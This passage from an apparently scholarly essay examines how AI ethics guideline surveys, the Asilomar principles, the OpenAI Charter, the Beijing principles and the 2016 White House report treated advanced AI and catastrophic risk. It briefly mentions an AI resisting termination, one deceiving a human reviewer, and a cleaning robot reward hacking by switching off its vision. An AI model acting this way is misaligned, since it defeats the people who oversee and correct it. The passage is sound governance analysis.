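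Only two of the 84 documents have an existential-risk organisation among their issuers. The Future of Life Institute issued the Asilomar principles, and the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) jointly with several other bodies, including OpenAI. Jobin and colleagues filed both under "miscellaneous" because neither fitted their types of issuer.

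Corrêa and colleagues classed 98 per cent of the documents as containing non-binding guidelines and 4.5 per cent as containing stricter rules; a few contained both. More than half only made recommendations to others, while 24 per cent proposed that the industry or the issuer govern itself.

### Agreement on the words

The table below shows how many documents in each of the two related surveys mention each principle, along with the nearest theme from Fjeld's group. "Non-maleficence", a term from medical ethics, means avoiding harm.

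| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Ienca and Vayena, 116 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) | 94% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) | 100% |
| Non-maleficence | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) | 81% (safety and security) |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) | 97% (accountability) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) | 97% |
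| Beneficence | 41 (49%) | 58 (50%) | no matching theme |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) | 48 (41%) | no matching theme |
| Trust | 28 (33%) | 41 (35%) | no matching theme |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | 20 (17%) | no matching theme |
| Dignity | 13 (15%) | 20 (17%) | no matching theme |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | 10 (9%) | no matching theme |

Fjeld's group identified three further themes: professional responsibility (78 per cent), human control of technology (69 per cent) and the promotion of human values (69 per cent). Corrêa and colleagues found that the same themes were most common in their larger sample. Reliability and safety, which they treated as one group of principles, appeared in 78 per cent of documents.

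The surveys agree on five principles, and Jobin and colleagues describe an emerging convergence around them, although no principle appears in all 84 of their documents. The agreement between surveys is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because the researchers were often reading the same texts. Ienca and Vayena used both of the other collections in the table as sources, and when Gornet and colleagues compared the lists, more than half of the documents in Fjeld's set were also in Jobin's. When a second team finds fairness in the same document, it confirms the first team's reading but provides little evidence about the documents that neither team found.

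The ranking also depends on the method. Gornet and colleagues filtered their 436 documents with the keywords that Jobin's team had listed for each principle. Trust ranked first with 279 documents, ahead of transparency with 257. Sustainability, near the bottom of the table above, came third with 159, and justice and fairness fell to 78. The filter for fairness must have been narrow, since words beginning with "fair" occur in 72 per cent of the same documents. Small differences in these percentages mean very little, since sustainability can rank above or below fairness in the same collection depending on the search method.

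All the percentages count only whether a document mentions a theme, so a company that gives safety one sentence counts the same as a professional society that gives it a chapter. In Ienca and Vayena's comparison of regions, for example, software marked a theme as present if any one of its words appeared once, and the words for transparency included "communication" and "showing".

Differences between issuers are more informative than the totals. According to Corrêa and colleagues, government bodies most often called for transparency (89.5 per cent of their documents), companies for reliability (87.5 per cent) and civil society groups for fairness (88.2 per cent). Ienca and Vayena found that companies worried less about discrimination than governments and academics did, and that they preferred technical fixes to the audits, appeals and legal remedies that public bodies favoured. In their discussion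 section, Ienca and Vayena instead attribute the preference for technical fixes to public actors, which may be a slip. Their findings are more credible, since Jobin and colleagues also trace technical solutions for transparency mainly to the private sector.

### What the issuers meant by transparency

Transparency is the most common principle in both of the larger hand-coded counts, so it is a good test of how meaningful the agreement between documents is. Ienca and Vayena found that companies tended to reduce transparency to "explainability", meaning technical methods that let an expert see how a system reached its output. For example, software that looks for tumours in scans might highlight the part of each image that most affected the result.

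The coding by Jobin and colleagues shows that other issuers wanted different things. The Royal College of Physicians wanted disclosure of the evidence for using AI, in this case studies showing that the software finds tumours. The Toronto Declaration, from the campaign groups Access Now and Amnesty International, calls for organisations to disclose that they use AI at all, so the hospital would have to announce it. The Institute of Business Ethics and the Green group in the European Parliament wanted source code. The Public Voice, a coalition of campaigners, wanted to know who was responsible for the system. The hospital could install the highlighting feature, keep everything else secret, and still claim to support a principle that 73 of the 84 documents share.

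These demands can't substitute for each other. An outsider can learn fairly little from the source code of a system trained on examples, because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training. A highlighted patch on a scan gives a doctor something to check in one case, but doesn't show how often the software is wrong. A patient who learns that the hospital uses AI can object, but still has no explanation of the system or its results.

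Definitions that sound similar can impose different duties. Corrêa and colleagues compared a framework from the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent with a guide from the accounting firm PwC. Tencent's text mentions audits and an individual's right to know. PwC wanted people to be able to "look under the hood" and wanted explanations suited to each audience, from regulators to consumers, but did not mention audits or rights. Tieto, a Finnish software company, said that its AI should explain itself, which seems to move part of the duty from the company to the product. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, suggested that AI should meet public expectations instead of having to be understandable. Jobin and colleagues still cite its text several times among those that call for transparency.

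Ienca and Vayena sorted the calls for openness into two groups, those about algorithms and data processing and those about the conduct of the people who build and use the systems. Governments and non-governmental organisations more often called for openness about conduct. The distinction matters for catastrophic risk because outsiders would need openness about conduct to learn that a laboratory had built something dangerous. Sony's call for disclosure of a system's possible impact is probably the closest to this among the items that Jobin and colleagues list. The figure of 87 per cent does not show how many issuers would have supported such disclosure.

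### Where catastrophic risk went in the coding

None of the eleven principles in Jobin's scheme is about advanced AI. A passage on human extinction would most naturally fall under non-maleficence, whose codes include safety, security, harm, precaution and prevention. Jobin and colleagues report that issuers used "harm" mainly to mean discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury, and less often lost skills, damage to infrastructure or harm to long-term social well-being. They list neither extinction nor loss of control over AI.

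The coding scheme partly explains that absence. The Asilomar principles and OpenAI's Charter are both in the collection, and both discuss AI well beyond the systems of the time. But Jobin and colleagues cite the Asilomar principles among the documents that warn of cyberwarfare and malicious hacking, and the Charter among those that want AI to benefit humanity and to avoid concentrating power. These labels are accurate but incomplete, and they make two documents about AGI look much like the others. The researchers also sometimes coded only the part of a document that listed principles. For the House of Lords report, they used only the pages proposing an AI code, so anything the committee wrote elsewhere about long-term risk could not have counted.

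This weakens one piece of apparent evidence for the displacement account, which predicts that documents would mention safety in words broad enough to seem to cover catastrophe. Sixty of the 84 documents do fall under a heading that broad, but the researchers chose the heading, and the documents themselves may have been specific about harms such as faulty cars or stolen data.

Corrêa and colleagues did look for long-term concern, and sorted the documents into three categories. The short-term category was for problems with existing AI, such as discrimination and opacity. The long-term category was for hypothetical problems with future systems, such as misaligned AGI. The third category combined the two. They classified 47 per cent of the documents as short-term, 52 per cent as combined and 2 per cent as long-term. Elsewhere they give the long-term figure as 1.5 per cent, which is three of the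 200 documents.

The combined category covers existential risk along with autonomous weapons, interference in democratic processes, environmental damage, job losses and the need to update schools. An organisation that wrote only about biased hiring software and retraining for displaced workers would qualify, so the 52 per cent doesn't show that half the documents took catastrophe seriously. Corrêa and colleagues add that academic institutions (66 per cent) and non-profits (33 per cent) think more about the long term. Those percentages look like shares of the small group of long-term documents, in which case they describe two academic texts and one non-profit text, too few to show much about either type of organisation.

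Corrêa's group found the lack of attention striking and suggested four explanations. The AI community might think the long-term problems are not real, not urgent, or less urgent than others, or it might not have heard of them. All four assume that an issuer who believed in the problem would have mentioned it, which is doubtful for many of these texts. The 84 documents in Jobin's collection include a statement on AI in radiology and a set of rules for automated driving, whose issuers would have had no reason to mention superintelligence there even if they feared it. The assumption is more reasonable for general statements, whose issuers could have raised the subject. Thilo Hagendorff, who reviewed 21 guidelines, also listed long-term risks among the subjects they neglect.

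As a third measure, Gornet and colleagues searched their 436 documents for "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" and found them in about 7 per cent, or roughly 30 documents. Their keywords for fairness, which included "bias", matched 48 per cent. Most of the documents that mentioned AGI also matched the keywords for fairness, and most matched those for regulation. Documents that mentioned AGI therefore usually discussed present problems too, so the two subjects overlapped a little more than the separate-tracks account would suggest.

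The 7 per cent could be too high or too low as a measure of concern. It includes anyone who used the term to dismiss it, and leaves out anyone who wrote about superintelligence or loss of human control without using the term. The early comparison *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* is unusual in having a category for AGI from the start. Gornet and colleagues describe AGI as a term commonly tied to "moral panic". In one of their analyses, technical vocabulary disappears from the documents that mention AGI, and they conclude that the subject has no technical interest. In another, the usual mixture of vocabularies persists, and they conclude that all kinds of actors use the term. Some 30 documents are too few to make either conclusion secure.

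### What the counts leave out

The surveys mostly give totals, which are not enough to test whether displacement happened. A test based on counts would have to show that the share of documents mentioning catastrophic risk fell during the boom, and rule out other reasons for the fall. Corrêa and colleagues did compare the most popular principles over time, and found that fairness, reliability and dignity led in 2014, accountability in 2017 and transparency in 2018. They did not publish a similar series for long-term concerns, though with only three purely long-term documents it would have shown little. Gornet and colleagues leave change over time to future work. Their collection isn't limited to the boom years, so some of the documents that mention AGI may be later.

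Counting the topics in these documents cannot show why organizations included them, and Schiff and colleagues found intent hard to establish even by reading the texts closely. A company would publish much the same sentence about bias whether it sincerely feared discrimination or feared a lawsuit.

The surveys also don't measure influence, because they give every document the same weight. The ethics commitments of OP Group, a Finnish financial company, have the same weight as the European Commission's expert guidelines, although officials all over Europe read the guidelines and presumably few people outside OP Group read its commitments. A low percentage would therefore understate the importance of catastrophic risk if the few documents that mentioned it were ones ministers used, and overstate it if ministers ignored them. Nor do the surveys cover the documents' effects after publication.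 Corrêa's group found practical tools for carrying out principles in only 2 per cent of their sample, which is a reason to doubt that the rest changed much, but an organisation can change its conduct without publishing its tools.

The surveys mostly cover documents from rich countries because the teams worked from languages their members knew. Gornet and colleagues restricted themselves to English and refused unofficial translations, on the grounds that a translator can impose Western meanings. In the collection of Jobin and colleagues, the United States accounts for 20 documents and Britain for 14, together more than a third, and no African or South American country appears except through international bodies. Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents, roughly twice as many, but South America, Africa and Oceania still make up less than 4.5 per cent of them. They cite African research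 on AI ethics and argue that the discussion in those regions took forms other than published guidelines.

The surveys' tilt towards English probably matters less for the question of displacement than for claims about worldwide agreement, since the interviews, the open letter and the famous book that spread the fear in 2014 and 2015 were also in English. China is the serious gap. Jobin's list has no Chinese document, Ienca and Vayena found three, and Corrêa's team found 11, five of them from academic institutions. None of the teams listed Chinese among its working languages. India, the next obvious case, has one document in Corrêa's sample, half a per cent of the total. If Chinese institutions were writing about advanced AI in these years, the surveys could only have found this in texts that somebody had already translated.

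## The documents that named advanced AI or loss of control

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, an early study by Yi Zeng and two colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared 27 documents on ten topics, including AGI. It found that most did not cover AGI or superintelligence, though the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter did. In 2019 Zeng drafted his own list of principles, which also covered the topic.

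### Counting mentions of AGI

The comparison relied on keywords. The researchers first chose a few by hand for each topic; those for AGI and superintelligence were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". They then expanded the lists with word2vec, a program that represents each word as a long row of numbers, based on the words that often appear near it in a large body of text (here, news articles). Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

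The researchers compared words using cosine similarity, which multiplies two words' rows of numbers position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two rows' lengths (a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squares). If each word had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. The researchers ranked candidate words by their similarity to each keyword, read down the ranking until they met one with an obviously different meaning, and kept only the words above it. This added "unfair" and "unfairness" to the list for "fairness". They counted a document as covering a topic if any word on the topic's list appeared in it even once.

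Like Gornet and colleagues' search for "AGI", this method can miss passages about advanced AI that use other words. Asilomar's principles on catastrophic and existential risks and on AI that improves itself contain none of the three hand-picked keywords. Only the last of the 23 principles, which mentions superintelligence, contains one. The researchers put "human control" and "under control" on the list for safety, so a warning about losing control of AI would count as safety, alongside sentences about product testing. The automatic expansion probably didn't help much with "AGI" either, because in American news the letters often stand for adjusted gross income, a figure on a tax return.

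The count also ignores how a word is used. The researchers noticed that the Asilomar principles treat "self-improvement" by AI as a danger, while the guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence treat "self-improvement" by researchers as a duty.

The project kept collecting documents. Zeng (2020), in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, counted at least 76 documents by the end of October 2020 and reported that none covered more than 70 per cent of a more detailed set of topics. The collection had passed 100 documents when Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, used it to look for themes shared across cultures. His ten themes include "long-term responsibility" but not AGI, and he drew them from his own reading of the project's keywords rather than a new count. Neither work gives a figure for AGI, so they can't show whether the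 share of documents that mention it rose or fell after 2018.

Hagendorff (2020) made a stronger claim, writing in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that the guidelines he reviewed do not discuss AGI. The published version compares 22 prominent guidelines on 22 issues. Privacy and fairness each appear in 18 guidelines and accountability in 17, but AGI is not among the issues listed.

His statement is wrong for at least four of the 22 guidelines. His sample includes the Asilomar principles, the OpenAI Charter, Zeng's Beijing list and the first version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which has a chapter on the subject. He set aside isolated mentions, except in texts so short that they consist of nothing else, and three of the four are short. By his own count, the Charter has 441 words, the Asilomar list 646 and the Beijing list 766. His statement is reasonable for the other guidelines.

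Hagendorff thought the omission defensible because AGI was "purely speculative", but he saw no good reason for the guidelines to leave out the hidden social and ecological harms of AI. He suggested that most guidelines came from computer scientists rather than philosophers, and that people without technical experience, such as Hawking, Musk and Gates, expressed the fear of superintelligence more often than "real" experts did. The second suggestion fits poorly with his remark, a few lines earlier, that significant parts of the AI community consider AGI and its dangers a likely scenario, and with the Asilomar principles, which more than a thousand AI researchers signed. He allowed that guidelines could address the subject by considering whether to prohibit some lines of research.

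### How the Asilomar principles came about

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers of the 2017 conference read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and condensed the list by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed the invitees and revised the list before the conference. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles and proposed changes, which produced some new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle. Finally, the organisers asked all the participants how far they supported each version, and kept only principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

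A 90 per cent threshold favours wording that almost nobody objects to. The vote also measured agreement only among attendees, whom an existential-risk organisation had invited. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its co-founders gave talks or sat on panels, and that the Future of Humanity Institute sent representatives. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told Gizmodo that the meeting was setting standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity" (reproduced on Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*). The vote is good evidence that mainstream researchers and people worried about extinction could endorse the same sentences, but not that 90 per cent of AI researchers shared the worry.

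The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values and five on "longer-term issues". Much of the middle group, including privacy, shared benefits and an explanation when AI contributes to a court's decision, would fit in a typical company's list of AI principles. Some principles outside the longer-term group also bear on advanced AI. Under principle 5, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety in a race, and under principle 10, the goals of "highly autonomous" systems should align with human values.

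### What principles 19 to 23 commit anyone to

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", states that, "there being no consensus", people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. A person could accept this and still think superintelligence very unlikely, because the principle only rules out planning as if it can't happen. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case by default. He reasoned that if AI turned out less capable than expected, the preparations would have done no harm.

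Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle, saying that no scientist should make unjustified assumptions, but he disliked it because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He considered that a distraction from nearer problems. He worried more about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI to kill all Americans, than about an AI deciding to do so by itself. The institute quoted him among the researchers who had signed. Someone could therefore endorse the list while holding a view of existential risk close to Crawford's, although the attack Weld feared would itself have been a catastrophe.

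Principle 20 states that advanced AI might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and that people should plan for it and manage it with matching care and resources. Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A disaster that would kill eight billion people and has one chance in 10,000 of happening has an expected toll of 800,000 deaths, far more than an accident certain to kill a thousand. A sceptic who put the chance at one in a trillion would get an expected toll of 0.008 deaths and could conclude that almost no effort was due. The sceptic and someone who accepted the higher estimate could both vote for principle 21, because it states how to weigh catastrophic risk but not how probable the catastrophe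 is. That probably helped it past the 90 per cent mark.

The drafters used "must" in only three of the 23 principles: principle 21, principle 22 and an earlier one on personal data. Most of the others use "should". Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate", which addresses Bostrom's fear of rapid self-improvement. Because of the word "designed", it doesn't cover a system that acquired the ability without its makers intending it. The principle also doesn't prohibit laboratories from building such systems, and it doesn't specify how strict the controls must be.

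Principle 23 also allows superintelligence to be developed, but "only" in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation. A company could declare good intentions and consider these conditions met. The Future of Life Institute later took a much harder position. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

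### California's endorsement

By 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others had signed the Asilomar AI Principles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). Signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The principles' most official support came from a state legislature.

Kevin Kiley, a member of the California Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting the principles in April 2018. The Assembly passed it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, as Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) records. The resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reprints all 23 and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. It passed with no votes against and put existential risk and superintelligence into an official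 state document.

The resolution committed the legislators to very little. Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley. Its preamble mentions medicine, law, finance, manufacturing and education, and apart from the reprinted principles it contains nothing about catastrophe. In the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), Kiley spoke of shared values, long-term planning and "California's competitive edge". The institute acknowledged in the same announcement that the principles create no enforceable rules, but called the vote historic.

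Officials' reading of the text became clearer five years later, when another member proposed a nearly identical resolution. It came before a committee in July 2023, six weeks after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), quotes that statement and says the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat", although it also reprints principle 21, which names existential risks. The staff may only have meant that the resolution was not mainly about extinction, and elsewhere they connected the principles with fears of it. But they recommended the principles for decisions on facial recognition, licence plate readers, social media algorithms and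 automated decision tools.

The Assembly passed the renewal by 74 votes to none in August 2023, and it then went to the Senate's judiciary committee. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) lists no action after that. The case is discouraging for the transmission account because the words about existential risk survived intact in an official text until public interest returned, but the officials who reread them then thought the text was about something else. It isn't a case of displacement either, because nothing in the analysis suggests that the 2018 resolution led anyone to neglect extinction.

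### The OpenAI Charter

The Asilomar principles address the whole field, while OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 is a pledge about the company's own work. The Charter concerns AGI, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use its influence so that AGI would benefit everyone, and to do the research needed to make it safe.

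The Charter's most unusual commitment was that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. Asilomar's principle 5 is also meant to prevent racing, but it doesn't describe a situation in which a particular organisation would have to give something up. OpenAI would, however, be the judge of whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to AGI.

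A reader who wanted to know what an organisation would do about AGI would learn more from the Charter than from the final edition of the IEEE's guidelines, although Hagendorff's scoring makes the Charter look like the thinnest document in his sample. He counted four ethical aspects in the Charter and 18 in the IEEE's guidelines, which have over 108,000 words. The Charter's existence is only weak evidence that principles spread concern about advanced AI to new people, because OpenAI's founders had set out to build AGI and would have had to say something about it whether or not other organisations were publishing lists.

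### The Beijing AI Principles

Chinese research institutions released the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* in May 2019. Most of its fifteen items concern issues with present systems, such as fairness, informed consent and employment. The last, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence", and adds that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI will always benefit society and nature. Another item says developers should improve the "controllability" of AI systems.

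The clause in the Beijing AI Principles uses weaker verbs than the Asilomar principles. It says research "should be encouraged" and designs "considered", while the Asilomar principles say efforts "must" match the expected impact. It also doesn't mention catastrophe or extinction. But Peking University, Tsinghua University and several national research institutes endorsed the Beijing list on the day of its release, and Hagendorff wrote that the Ministry of Science and Technology backed it. Individuals signed the Asilomar principles, but no comparable group of universities endorsed them.

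This clause has an unusually clear origin. Zeng was the lead drafter, and in the 2018 comparison he and his colleagues had recommended "long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) because most existing documents lacked it. Within about a year, the recommendation became a principle in a new document, under nearly the same name.

Zeng's later career also fits the transmission account. His *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) proposed a global AI safety committee that would include every country. At the time, he sat on UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics and China's national committee for AI governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) survey *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that he told the UN Security Council that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short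 and the long term. He also signed the 2023 call for a pause in giant AI experiments. By MIRI's account, he has since joined the leadership of CnAISDA, China's AI safety body.

It is harder to say what the Beijing principles contributed to this. Zeng wanted planning for AGI before he drafted them, so his concern might have lasted without the clause. His work on ethics principles may have earned him the seats from which he later spoke about extinction, or his position as an AI scientist may have been enough. Still, he worked on ordinary AI ethics and on superintelligence at the same time, and he used official positions in ethics to warn about the larger danger. The separate-tracks account gives no reason to expect people like him, though a few would be consistent with it.

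### Clauses that cover advanced AI without naming it

Other documents contain requirements that would apply to a superintelligence if one existed. The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, published by the Public Voice coalition in 2018, oblige an institution to terminate an AI system if people can no longer control it. The coalition was mainly concerned with automated decisions about individuals, but the duty would apply to the system that Bostrom feared as well as to a bank's lending software that nobody could correct any longer.

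The duty to terminate would also be least useful in that case, because a system capable enough to escape human control might be able to resist termination. The duty is still useful before control is lost, since an institution that expects to have to terminate a system has a reason to keep a working means of doing so.

The University of Montreal developed the Montreal Declaration and published it in 2018. Under its principle of prudence, AI developers should anticipate harmful consequences and take measures against them. None of its ten principles is specifically about AGI. As Zeng and colleagues observed, the declaration does promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", which could include an AI that had feelings and so extend the declaration's protection to advanced AI as well as people.

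Some texts presuppose or dismiss advanced AI without using the standard terms. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wrote that an AI must obey the society's ethical guidelines as its members do if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society", a condition that makes little sense for simple software such as a spam filter. The IEEE recommended that autonomous systems always be subordinate to human judgement and control. IBM, by contrast, declared in 2017 that its systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". A company that believes this has no reason to prepare for losing control of AI, and its principles give readers some reason to think that nobody else needs to prepare either. The displacement account requires this kind of reassurance, and IBM's sentence comes closer to providing it than any vague promise of safety does.

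| Document | Names AGI or superintelligence? | Main requirement bearing on advanced AI | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Superintelligence | Planning in proportion to expected impact; strict controls on self-improving systems | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | AGI | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | OpenAI |
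| Universal Guidelines, 2018 | Neither | Terminate a system that people can no longer control | The institution responsible for the system |
| Montreal Declaration, 2018 | Not in its ten principles | Foresee harmful consequences and guard against them | People who develop AI |
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Both | Encourage research on the risks; consider strategic designs | Nobody in particular |

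### Whether a general clause counts as transmission

The strength of the transmission account depends a good deal on whether clauses like the duty to terminate count as concern about advanced AI. If they do, most documents from the boom expressed that concern. Hagendorff found safety or cybersecurity in 16 of the 22 guidelines he reviewed and human oversight, control or auditing in 12, Fjeld's group found human control in most of the documents it reviewed, and the OECD adopted a principle on safety. Very few documents expressed the concern if they had to name the danger to count.

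A general clause can cover things its drafters never imagined. A by-law that bans vehicles from a park covers electric scooters, even if it was passed before they existed. General wording may also do more good than naming a specific danger. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that says it takes long-term risks seriously, argue that too much attention to "superintelligence" or AGI undermines governance when highly capable models already need it. On their view, a rule about control that officials apply to today's systems would be more useful than a rule about superintelligence that they never apply. California's experience partly supports this, since naming existential risk did not get legislators to act on it.

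A court can decide that a rule about vehicles covers scooters, but no court interprets the Universal Guidelines. They are voluntary, so their general clauses cover superintelligence only if the people who apply them choose to read them that way. Unless those people already worry about superintelligence, they will probably choose measures that suit ordinary software, such as a human reviewer for disputed decisions. A reviewer can catch a loan model's mistakes but might be no protection against a system that deceived the reviewer.

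Engineers and lawyers wanted people to stay in control of cars, weapons and medical devices for reasons unrelated to *Superintelligence*, and they would have asked for the same in AI if Bostrom had never written the book. A clause on human control is therefore poor evidence that the alarm of 2014 and 2015 influenced its drafters. Such a clause also doesn't help to choose between the accounts, because the displacement account predicts it too.

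General clauses should therefore count as transmission only where there is some sign that the drafters had advanced AI in mind or that someone later applied the clause to it. The IEEE's sentence on human control meets this test because the same initiative devoted a chapter to AGI. So does the Beijing item on controllability, because its lead drafter was already writing about superintelligence. The duty to terminate is harder to classify. A campaigner could have written it with only lending software in mind, but it is one of the few clauses of the period that require an institution to give up a system altogether, and a regulator worried about advanced AI could adopt it almost unchanged.

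## What governments and international bodies adopted

In October 2016, before most of the principles documents existed, the United States government openly described the dangers of superintelligence, including extinction, and concluded that they should hardly affect policy. Most of the strategies and recommendations that governments and international bodies adopted over the next five years left the subject out.

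### The White House report of 2016

In May 2016 the White House set up a subcommittee on AI with members from twenty departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the CIA. One of its tasks was to watch for milestones in AI. Officials held five public workshops, collected 161 written comments and published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Much of the report is about self-driving vehicles, drones, research funding, jobs and fairness.

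About a page of the report deals with general AI. The council described a scenario much like Bostrom's, in which machines could leave people "extinct at worst". It attributed the idea to science fiction and to recent statements by industry leaders. It concluded that worries about such machines "should have little impact on current policy".

The council's main reason was that, in the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It held that officials could best prepare for speculative risks by tackling present problems of security, privacy and safety, and by investing in research on longer-term capabilities. The council used this reasoning to explain why the future risk needed almost no policy of its own, whereas Baum argued from a similar premise that people worried about present AI and people worried about future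 AI could work together.

If the same policies are best whether or not the fears are justified, nobody has to estimate how likely the disaster is. But the council said the two sets of policies were "almost" the same, so the probability could still matter. Suppose that one extra measure, such as requiring laboratories to report their most ambitious projects, would do 1 unit of harm in either case and prevent 100 units if the fears were justified. If the probability that they are justified is p, the expected gain is 100p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 1 per cent. When the possible harm is extinction, even a small difference between the two sets of policies could matter a great deal, and the council did not say what the difference was.

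The council also relied on what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The covering letter, from two senior White House officials, called such a system very unlikely within 20 years. But the council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Anyone who accepted both estimates would have to place nearly all of the probability of its arrival by 2040 in the four years after 2036. The council added in a footnote that forecasts reaching more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss, which is a reason to distrust both the survey and the consensus.

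Professional bodies had encouraged this view. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told officials that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom presented it, and another association of computer scientists wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) includes both comments, along with those of existential-risk organisations. Industry was not unanimous. A respondent from Boeing thought that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

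The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told officials that private ventures were already making serious efforts to address practical and speculative concerns about AI. It gave OpenAI as its example and thought that such efforts put the private sector ahead of the curve on AGI and superintelligence. The displacement account depends on this kind of reassurance, which in this case concerned catastrophic risk in particular. But the think tank cited a company's mission rather than a list of principles, and its comment doesn't show that any official was persuaded.

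#### Watching for milestones

The council wanted some warning if general AI came closer. It had asked researchers what the signs would be, and they gave three types of answer:

- A single system might manage a wider range of loosely defined tasks, as a robot would if it could do all the housework a person can.
- One method might replace several that researchers had previously needed for different problems.
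- Researchers might solve a specific problem such as transfer learning, so that a model trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French.

The council recommended that the subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on such milestones, that the government track progress abroad, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach a milestone. President Obama described a similar approach in an interview with Wired, saying it was prudent to look for benchmarks so that a later generation would "see it coming and figure it out".

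This plan works only if the warning comes early enough for a government to do research, pass laws and build institutions. Commercial laboratories regularly published their findings in 2016, but the council recognised that competition might make them more secretive, which would make progress harder to monitor.

The recommendation on milestones also had no deadline, unlike the one on jobs. The council wanted a further study of automation by the end of the year, and the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) on 20 December. The Obama administration left office a month later. Governments commonly favoured economic questions, and Ienca and Vayena observed that their documents put particular emphasis on the labour market.

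#### Safety without superintelligence

The council's chapter on safety draws more on research on long-term risk than its page on general AI suggests. It quotes five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision instead of cleaning, a failure known as reward hacking. The Future of Humanity Institute had recommended research on reward hacking to the White House as a way to address long-term concerns. Officials could therefore support some of the work Bostrom wanted with only near-term uses, such as household robots, in mind.

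The council also wrote that developers should not deploy a system unless they have justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. That condition would cover a superintelligence, but the council addressed the accompanying recommendation on safety engineering to AI professionals and their societies rather than to a regulator.

MIRI, which wanted governments to take superintelligence seriously, called the result "very promising" and highlighted the advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. The sentence about "little impact" in the same paragraph could be quoted as evidence of dismissal. Both readings are fair, since the council supported research on the risk but rejected the risk as a basis for policy.

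### The OECD Recommendation of 2019

Three years later, the OECD produced the text that most governments eventually used. Its digital economy committee decided in May 2018 to convene the expert group, which met four times, in Paris, Massachusetts and Dubai. The committee approved a draft in mid-March 2019, about a month after the last meeting, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. One year is fast for an agreement among dozens of governments, and it left little time to settle disputed questions such as how likely superintelligence is.

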